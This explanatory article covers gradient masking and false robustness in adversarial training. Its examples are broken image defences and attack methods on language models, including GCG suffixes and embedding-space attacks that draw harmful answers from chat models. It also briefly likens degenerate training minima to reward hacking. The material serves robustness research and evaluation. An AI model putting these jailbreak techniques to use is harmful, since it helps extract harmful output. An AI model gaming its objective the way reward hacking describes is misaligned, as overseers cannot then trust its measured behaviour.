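# Gradient masking and false robustness in models trained against weak attacks

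## What does adversarial training do, and what makes an attack weak?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to resist inputs altered to make it fail. During training, an algorithm called an attack searches for altered inputs that the model currently gets wrong, and the model learns to answer them correctly. Researchers first developed the method on image classifiers, which label pictures as, for example, "cat" or "stop sign". They later applied it to large language models, where the aim is to prevent harmful answers rather than wrong labels.

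The model learns only from the altered inputs that the attack finds. If the attack searches poorly, the model can still fail on most of the harmful inputs after training, and a test that repeats the same search will miss them too, making the model look robust when it is not.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err, and it usually differs only slightly from an ordinary input that the model handles well. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed one network's label for a photograph by altering pixels by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. They allowed larger changes to handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the range from white to black at each pixel. People can still read such digits, but a neural network misread 89.4% of them.

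Any definition of an adversarial example must limit what the attacker can change, since an attacker who can change everything could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the common rule, which is that the distance between the original input x and the altered input must not exceed a small number ε, the radius. The perturbation set is all the changes this rule permits. For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a radius of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 lets an attacker change every value by up to 8.

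This is a convention, and not a very realistic one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) points out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel can count as a huge change under such measures, although nobody would notice it. Carlini and colleagues agree that the convention is unrealistic but keep it because it is precise, and because a model that fails on these small changes will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions.

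Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an input from the data D and y its correct label, θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts, and δ is a change from the perturbation set S. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is over the permitted changes to each input, with the model held fixed. The attacker's problem is to find the change that raises the loss most, and the algorithm that tries to solve it during training is called the inner attack. The outer minimum is over θ, which training adjusts to reduce the average loss on the altered inputs. Since this changes the model, the old alterations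 may no longer be the worst ones, and the attack has to run again on the next batch.

This objective is attractive because a small inner maximum guarantees that no permitted change to the input can cause a large loss, whatever method an attacker uses. But the guarantee applies only to the true maximum. For a deep network, the loss has many separate peaks inside the perturbation set, and training uses whichever peak the inner attack reaches. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which says that the loss at a true maximiser gives the outer minimisation a correct direction. They acknowledge that their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, partly because the attack finds only approximate maximisers, and rely instead on experiments in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

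### One step or many

Most inner attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For an image this is a list with one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the full radius in that direction:

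$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For a linear model such as logistic regression, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the radius ε. On the task of telling 3s from 7s, it raised a logistic regression model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Linear models are this vulnerable because small changes to many inputs add up. With n input values and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the model's score by εmn, which becomes large when n is in the thousands. Deep networks are only roughly linear, so the slope at the starting point, which FGSM uses, may be quite different from the slope at the edge of the radius.

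Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and looking again after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

At step t the attack recomputes the gradient at the point it has reached and moves each value by the step size α. If the move has carried it out of the perturbation set, the projection Π returns it to the nearest permitted point. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss; it descends on the negative of the loss.)

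The radius in these formulas is part of the rules, while the number of steps, their size and the number of starting points are settings of the search. An attack can follow the rules and still be weak because of any of these settings. Four steps of size 1 cannot change any pixel value by more than 4, so at a radius of 8 they cannot reach the edge of the set. Very large steps move the search from one edge to the opposite one, past any peak in between. Restarts repeat the search from other random points in the set and keep the best result, which helps when a single run has climbed a low peak.

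Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a PGD inner attack with seven steps of size 2 and a radius of 8. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps, and 45.8% under twenty. Restarts also lowered the accuracy of a network for handwritten digits, from 93.2% against 40 steps from one starting point to 90.4% against 40 steps from each of twenty. These gaps are modest, and accuracy falls slowly as the search improves, roughly as one would hope for a model that has become harder to fool. Other defences have withstood attacks for a long time before failing. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) mentions one that failed only when PGD had 10,000 restarts.

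An attack is weak when it regularly misses harmful inputs in the perturbation set. Weakness therefore depends on the model being attacked. Carlini and colleagues stress that no attack is strongest against every model, because each relies on assumptions about the model, and a method that works well on one network may do badly on another.

Researchers use weak inner attacks mainly because strong ones take a lot of computation. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that each round of training with a T-step inner attack takes T + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, so a seven-step attack takes eight times as much and a one-step attack takes twice as much.

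### From pixels to tokens

An attacker can't change text in tiny steps the way they can change a pixel. Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of numbers that represents it in all later computation. An attacker who can only write text has to choose among whole tokens, with nothing in between. The number of possible choices also grows quickly with length, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10⁸⁹ possible twenty-token suffixes.

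Gradients can still help a search through text, though only as hints. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the attack that *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced, uses them to shortlist promising replacements at each position. It then runs the model on a random selection from the shortlist to measure the actual loss, and makes the single swap that lowers it most. (In attacks on language models the loss usually measures the distance from a harmful answer that the attacker wants, so the attacker pushes it down.)

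After the lookup, however, the model computes with continuous numbers, so an attacker can take gradient steps as on an image. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, did this to the chat model Llama 2 7B with no limit on the size of the changes. They obtained the opening of a compliant answer to every harmful request in their test set, after fewer than nine passes through the model on average. The resulting vectors don't correspond to any words, so nobody could type them. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) also leaves the size of the change unlimited, because it aims to find the worst output a model can produce. Training needs a limit, because without one a competent attack should always succeed eventually, and the model would have nothing to learn.

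Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, accordingly put the min-max objective back together with embeddings in the place of pixels. If E(v) is the embedding of token v, the attacker may replace each E(vᵢ) in the prompt by E(vᵢ) + δᵢ, provided that no δᵢ is larger than ε. The attack climbs towards a chosen harmful answer ŷ:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla \log f(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

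where f is the probability the model gives to that answer. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), then teaches the model to refuse on the altered prompt. The saving is large. An earlier method that used GCG as its inner attack needed 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for one adversarial example, against ten of each for CAT. Work on this line continues: *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extends it by giving harder adversarial examples more weight.

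### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in the access they need. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute exact gradients. FGSM, PGD, GCG and embedding attacks are all white-box.

A gradient-free attack uses only the model's outputs. It can estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time and watching the output, but Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that this takes 120,001 queries per gradient for a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) use random directions instead, which takes fewer queries. They also note that an exact gradient reflects only the immediate surroundings of a point, while a gradient-free method compares outputs a measurable distance apart and so can detect a slope that the exact gradient does not show.

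In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on another model and tries them on the target. Success depends on how similar the two models are. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 50.0% when seven-step PGD ran on the network itself, 64.2% when the examples came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy without adversarial training. High accuracy against transferred examples is therefore poor evidence of robustness.

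### Why a failed attack proves so little

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the model stays correct under every change in the perturbation set. Checking every change is intractable in general, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, so evaluators run an attack and count the inputs on which it fails. This count can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it, because a different attack might succeed on the inputs where the first one failed.

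Suppose a model answers 100 test inputs correctly, and an attack then breaks 30 of them. Its true robust accuracy on those inputs is at most 70%. If a better attack under the same rules breaks 80, the bound falls to 20%. The 70% figure was a valid upper bound, but reporting it as the model's robustness would have been badly wrong. The 20% figure may also be too high. If the first attack broke five of the 20 inputs that the second one missed, the bound drops to 15%.

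For this reason, Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends combining attacks input by input instead of reporting the best single one. In his example, two attacks each fool the model on a different one of two inputs, so each gives an error rate of 50% and together they give 100%. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on robustness, but Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that such proofs mostly required networks built for the purpose. For language models, evaluators usually report the attack success rate, which is a lower bound on the true share of breakable prompts, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robustness.

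In June 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* reported that existing text attacks seldom got harmful output from chat models. It suggested that either the models were robust or the attacks were too weak to test their robustness. The GCG attack, published the following month, broke models of this kind.

False robustness is measured resistance that wholly or partly disappears under a stronger attack allowed by the same rules. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares a text-retrieval model before and after adversarial training. With a small search budget, training seemed to cut attack success far more than it did with a wider search allowed up to four times as many steps.

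To refute a robustness claim, an attack must follow the same rules as the claim. An attack that succeeds only at a larger radius does not refute a claim about a smaller one. This is easy to overlook with language models, because a jailbreak that adds twenty tokens to a prompt is not a small change to the embeddings of the original tokens. Its success shows that the model is unsafe in use, but does not by itself show that training failed within the perturbation set used in training.

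Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as its average loss under the worst permitted changes minus its average loss under the changes that the attack finds. Adversarial training lowers the loss that the inner attack can find. That loss can fall because the worst-case loss has fallen or because obscurity has grown, for instance through gradient masking, where the gradients no longer lead to harmful inputs that still exist. The training curve alone looks the same in both cases, so a model trained against a weak attack may still have harmful inputs that the attack has stopped finding.

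## What is gradient masking, and what did broken image defences show?

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) introduced the term gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. Its output stays constant across a region and then jumps to another label, so an attack has no slope to follow, even if a small change to the input would produce a wrong label.

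Papernot and colleagues got past such defences without using the target's gradients. They sent inputs to the target, recorded the labels it returned, and trained a substitute network to reproduce them. They then used the substitute to craft adversarial examples for a transfer attack, and a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. The method works against masking because the substitute has ordinary gradients, whatever the defence has done to the target's.

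Defenders can also mask gradients by accident. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) notes that a defender may produce gradients that are too small, too noisy or point the wrong way without intending or knowing it. Besides misleading attacks, masked gradients inflate the CLEVER score, which is meant to give a lower bound on the change needed to fool a model.

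### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation. It changes the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns the network's raw scores (the logits z) into probabilities. The changed version divides every logit by a temperature T:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

The defender trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses its probabilities as labels for training a second network of the same size at the same temperature. The defender then sets the temperature back to 1 before putting the second network into use. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), also led by Papernot, introduced the method and reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. After distillation, the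 average size of the gradients was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 test photographs, compared with 8 photographs before. The paper took these smaller gradients as a sign that the network had become smoother and so less sensitive to small changes.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a more mundane explanation for the defence's apparent robustness. A network trained at temperature 100 has to produce logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence, and the logits stay that large when the temperature returns to 1. The summed size of the logits averaged 482, against 5.8 without distillation. With logits this large, the softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by the same two researchers, explains that the other probabilities are usually so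 small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero, which makes the gradient zero too.

Carlini and Wagner made the gradient usable by dividing the logits by T again before computing it. Dividing by a constant doesn't change which logit is largest, so the classifier's predictions stay the same. With this and two smaller changes, they got the network to assign the wrong label they had chosen to 96.4% of digits, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of digits against an undefended network, so distillation had added no protection against it.

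*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) had reported that the method also stops the one-step attack FGSM. Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM kept failing even after they divided the logits, and this remained unexplained. But when Papernot and colleagues computed FGSM examples on an undistilled substitute, those examples fooled the distilled network at every temperature they tried. The distilled network therefore still had adversarial examples that a single step in the right direction could reach.

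Papernot and colleagues also counted one form of adversarial training as masking. They trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples with a radius of 0.15, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and attacked it at 0.3. FGSM fooled the network 10.12% of the time using the network's own gradients and 38.54% of the time using a substitute's. The attack radius was twice the training radius, so these results don't refute a claim of robustness at 0.15. But the substitute's higher success rate suggests masking, because the target's exact gradients should help an attacker more than a substitute's. With a training radius of 0.3, both attacks almost always failed (0.91% and 1.31%).

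### Masking by design

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, separated masking that a model learns from masking that a designer builds in. In learned masking, the whole model is differentiable, but training has produced parameters whose gradients mislead an attack, as can happen with one-step adversarial training. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" only for masking that results from the defence's design. An attacker can study that design and work around the part responsible, whereas learned masking is spread through the parameters and requires a longer search or a different kind of attack.

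They described three kinds of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding is an example. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it was, which makes the derivative zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues got a gradient back with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real encoding when it computes the model's output, and puts a smooth ramp in its place only when it computes the gradient. For a defence that merely cleans up the image, with a preprocessor g whose output is close to its input, the approximation can be as simple as pretending that g does nothing:

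$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Each of these gradients is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out. Keeping the real defence in the forward computation was important, because using the approximation in both directions made the attack much weaker or made it fail completely.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they run. One such defence resized every image to a random size and padded it with zeros at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one draw says little about the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), is to average the gradient over many draws t, which is legitimate because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

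$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

The designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model erred in all ten runs.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long computation before classifying. PixelDefend uses a generative network to redraw the image, pixel by pixel, as a more probable one within the radius. This is equivalent to running an extremely deep network, and a gradient passed back through it shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. BPDA again avoided the problem by skipping the long computation in the backward pass. Another remedy, reparameterisation, searches only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the nearest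 one that a generator G can produce, so the attack searches over the generator's input z and submits G(z). Such adversarial images exist, and a perfect version of the defence would leave them unchanged. The actual version is imprecise enough to alter them, so the theoretically best attack failed in practice, and BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against white-box attackers, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The table shows before-and-after figures for four of the seven, and for adversarial training with PGD. The rows use different datasets and perturbation sets, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

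| Defence | Source of masking | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Shattered gradients | 80% | 30% |
| Thermometer encoding alone | Shattered gradients | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | Shattered gradients and randomness | over 60% | 0% |
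| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic gradients | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding gradients | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | 45.8% | 47% |

Of the remaining three, stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random, fell to 0% accuracy under attack. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that took a single gradient step. A detector of adversarial examples fell to 5%, although its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence. Defense-GAN kept 55%.

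Adversarial training with PGD held up because the attackers could find no masking to remove. The method adds no non-differentiable step and no randomness at inference. Ordinary gradient attacks already succeeded on about half the images, and Mądry and colleagues had run all the checks for masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The other defence that held up, cascade adversarial training, claimed only about 15% accuracy at half the perturbation radius, where PGD training keeps more than 70%.

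The first row of the table, thermometer encoding, is the most relevant to weak inner attacks. This defence also used adversarial training, with seven steps of an attack designed for the encoded images. That attack was weak, and the model learned to withstand it, with 80% accuracy. Its accuracy against BPDA was 30%, lower than the 47% of a model trained with PGD on plain pixels. The encoding had made the model less robust by weakening the attack used in training.

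### Logit pairing

In the logit pairing case there was no component to blame. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, proposed adding a penalty to adversarial training that grows when the network's logits differ between an image and its adversarial version:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(\theta,x),\, f(\theta,x+\delta^{*})\big)\Big]$$

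Here D measures the difference between the two sets of logits f, δ* is the change the inner attack found, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The result is an ordinary differentiable network. Its designers reported 27.9% accuracy at a radius of 16 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with 1.5% for standard adversarial training.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, began with the designers' own evaluation code and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100, which already lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the exact wrong label it aimed for on 98.6% of images. Plots of the loss around test images showed why the short attack had failed. The surface was sometimes lower near the original image and bumpier than that of an undefended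 network, so PGD took longer to climb it. (The designers accepted the result but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.)

Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that the method departs from the min-max objective. It minimises the loss on unaltered images as well as attacked ones, and its inner attack pushes each image towards one chosen wrong label instead of maximising the loss. This attack can miss another wrong label that is easier to reach.

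Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence does not make a model more robust if it only forces an attacker to take more steps, even fifty times as many. In their view, if two models are equally breakable but one takes a second to break and the other takes ten, the second is no more robust. This seems right for image classifiers, since a thousand gradient steps take an attacker very little time.

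In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the whole family of logit pairing methods, including two variants that take less compute because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of different unaltered images similar, and logit squeezing keeps all logits small. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 handwritten digits at a perturbation radius of 76.5 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The small PGD steps were 2.55 and the large ones were 50. The last column gives accuracy under a gradient-free attack that uses random directions.

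| Network | PGD, 40 small steps, one start | PGD, 200 large steps, one start | PGD, 200 large steps, 10,000 starts | Gradient-free attack, one start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| PGD adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

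The two low-compute methods had almost no robustness, but only a thorough search revealed this. For some digits, PGD reached a low peak in the loss from nearly every starting point and found an adversarial example only from a rare one. The gradient-free attack also failed to expose the problem, because it too has to climb the loss surface and a single run can get stuck on the same bumps.

Adversarial logit pairing did better in these tests than on ImageNet. It roughly matched PGD adversarial training on digits and beat it by 3.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy of one of the designers' released models fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the method may add some robustness, but much less than its designers had claimed. They could not rule out that even this gain came from the distorted loss surface.

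Goodfellow, one of the three designers, had also co-authored the paper that named gradient masking, so knowing about the problem was evidently not enough to avoid it.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Much of this history still applies to more recent defences. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced a classifier that takes as input several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise and shifts. It draws a separate prediction from each of many layers inside the network and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. This rule rescales the predictions so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes a middling score for each class, such as the third highest, instead of the average. This is meant to force an attacker to fool many layers at once. The defence was tested with AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks, at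 a radius of 8. Without any adversarial training, it reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also pointed out that when they optimised an image against the model, the changes looked to people like the target class, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produce changes that look like noise. Robust models often show this resemblance, which also suggested that the gradients were informative.

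Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, still found severe masking. They plotted the loss and saw many spikes, most of which vanished when they held the random choices constant. To test the original attack, they then retrained the classifier's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time.

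Their own attack combined known techniques, and they reported accuracy after adding each one. The models came from the designers' public code and score slightly lower than the larger models in the original paper.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
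| With gradients averaged over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while computing the attack. The finished examples were then tested against the complete defence, including CrossMax, so the result counts against the defence as designed. The figures come from 100 test images and vary by about two percentage points between runs, which is small compared with the 50-point drop.

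The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced the error to a bug in the attack. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of 8 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version.

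The remaining dispute is fairly narrow. Fort measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with properly bounded attacks on a stronger version of the model, and called the figure preliminary. That is above 13.8%, but less than half of the 48% first reported. He also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture, most of the audience took an altered picture of a house for a road, as the model had. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two images and the audience chose from a short list of classes. Zhang and colleagues agree that some of their adversarial changes are interpretable but find that others are not. In any case, interpretable gradients did not prevent masking and are poor evidence of robustness.

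### Masking without a defence

Gradients can be masked even in models that nobody has tried to make robust, as Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found in *Busting the Paper Ballot*. They trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. The task was easy, and most of the models were almost always right. When they ran PGD on one of them, a ResNet-20 trained on clearly marked and clearly empty bubbles, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles they tried.

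The cause was the rounding that had undone the attacks on defensive distillation. For one test image, an artificial mark designed to lie close to the border between filled and empty, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The softmax should give the second class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the computation rounded to zero, leaving the probabilities at exactly 1 and 0. With the usual loss, the gradient passed back from the last layer is

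$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (\tilde{y} - y)\,W$$

where ỹ holds the predicted probabilities, y the correct ones, W the weights of the last layer and h its input. If ỹ and y are both (1, 0), the difference is zero, and so is every gradient that depends on it, back to the pixels. A similar-looking artificial mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still gave a usable gradient. No temperature was involved. The models had simply become extremely confident on an easy task.

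Mahmood and colleagues solved the problem by attacking the difference between the two logits, which involves no softmax and doesn't saturate. The choice of loss also made a large difference for a second ResNet-20, whose training data also included ambiguous marks. Under a strong version of PGD with the usual loss, its accuracy was 16.8% at a radius of 4, 30.4% at 8 and 64.7% at 16. These figures can't be valid measurements of robustness, because a larger radius only gives the attacker more options. At 255 the attacker could replace the whole image, yet the model still scored 64.4%. When the attack used the logit difference, accuracy was 0% at every radius from 4 upwards.

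But masking did not always hide much vulnerability. The ResNet-20 trained only on clear bubbles had 100% accuracy under both versions of the attack at a radius of 8. At 32, its accuracy under the better attack was still 92.1%, and the results differed widely only at larger radii. Zero gradients mean that a test cannot be trusted, but a better test may still show that the model resists small changes. For two of the other models, a linear classifier and a vision transformer called CaiT, the choice of loss made practically no difference.

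Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to see masking in classifiers without any defence, but an earlier finding qualifies this. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, 2021) studied models trained to protect the privacy of the people in their data by limiting the influence of each training example and adding noise to the updates. In one of its two network designs, with high noise and a loose limit on each example's influence, PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached full success, however many more steps it took. Other researchers had seen the same plateau and concluded that private training also makes models more robust.

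## How can a model learn to defeat only the attack it is trained on?

A model trained against a weak attack can lower its loss by making that attack fail, without becoming robust. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, called this a degenerate minimum and found it in networks trained against one-step attacks.

### Two minima of one objective

Training with FGSM replaces the inner maximum of the min-max objective with the loss at a single point, the altered input that FGSM produces:

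$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}},\, y)\big]$$

The parameters θ affect this loss in two ways. They determine how the model answers the altered input, and they also determine which altered input it gets, because the attack takes its direction from the model's own gradient. A flexible enough network can therefore bring the training loss close to zero in two very different states. In a robust model, no permitted change causes a large loss:

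$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0$$

In a degenerate one, the FGSM point is harmless and other permitted changes are not:

$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective by behaving in ways its designer did not want.

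Training against FGSM can bend the loss surface because it lowers the loss at the point where the attack lands, on the edge of the perturbation set. If the slope at the original image still points that way, the loss has to rise and fall again in between. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) compared the gradient at an image with the gradient further along the FGSM direction on CIFAR-10. In a network trained on one-step attacks, the two gradients diverged faster along that direction than along a random one. At distances between about 1 and 3, on the 0 to 255 scale, their average correlation was slightly negative. Going further in the original direction from there lowers the loss, so a full-sized step goes past the points where the loss is higher.

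The loss surface becomes curved during FGSM training. According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM and PGD raise the loss by similar amounts early in this training, but later PGD raises it far more than FGSM does. When the model is trained with PGD instead, the gap stays small throughout.

### Measurements on one-step training

Tramèr and colleagues mainly tested an ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). Kurakin and colleagues had trained it against Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that takes one full step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. They knew that attacks with many steps still broke the network. But those attacks transferred poorly between models, so Kurakin and colleagues expected the network to resist attackers who could not see its parameters.

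Tramèr and colleagues measured how well Step-LL worked by comparing the loss it reached with the loss an iterative attack reached. The ratio was 19% on an undefended Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. On two of their handwritten-digit networks, adversarial training lowered it from 17% and 25% to 0%. Unlike in defensive distillation, the gradients had not vanished. They were larger on average than in the undefended Inception network (0.17 against 0.10), but they no longer predicted the loss well further from the input.

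The table gives error rates, so higher numbers mean a more successful attack. The ImageNet rows use Step-LL at a radius of 16, and the digit rows use FGSM at a radius of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The transfer column gives the error rate for the most successful of the other source networks.

| Network | Undefended, own gradient | Trained, own gradient | Trained, transferred attack | Trained, random step first |
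|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 69.6% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% |
| ImageNet, Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% |
| Digits, convolutional network A | 64.7% | 2.2% | 10.7% | 14.8% |
| Digits, convolutional network B | 85.0% | 11.6% | 8.9% | 11.1% |
| Digits, network B without input dropout | 75.7% | 4.3% | 17.9% | 40.6% |
| Digits, convolutional network C | 81.8% | 3.7% | 29.3% | 17.1% |
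| Digits, fully connected network D | 92.4% | 25.5% | 32.1% | 47.5% |

The best transferred attack caused a 43.8% error rate on the undefended Inception v3, compared with 69.6% for an attack using the network's own gradient. After adversarial training, the best transferred attack causes more errors than one using the network's own gradient in every row except network B's, the same sign of masking as in the digit classifier of Papernot and colleagues. The trained Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of unaltered images, so the attack using its own gradient added less than five percentage points of error.

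The last column comes from an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed to get away from the bent region around the image. It moves every pixel value by half the radius in a random direction, computes the gradient there, and uses the other half of the radius for one gradient step:

$$x' = x + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sgn}(\mathcal{N}(0,I)), \qquad x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

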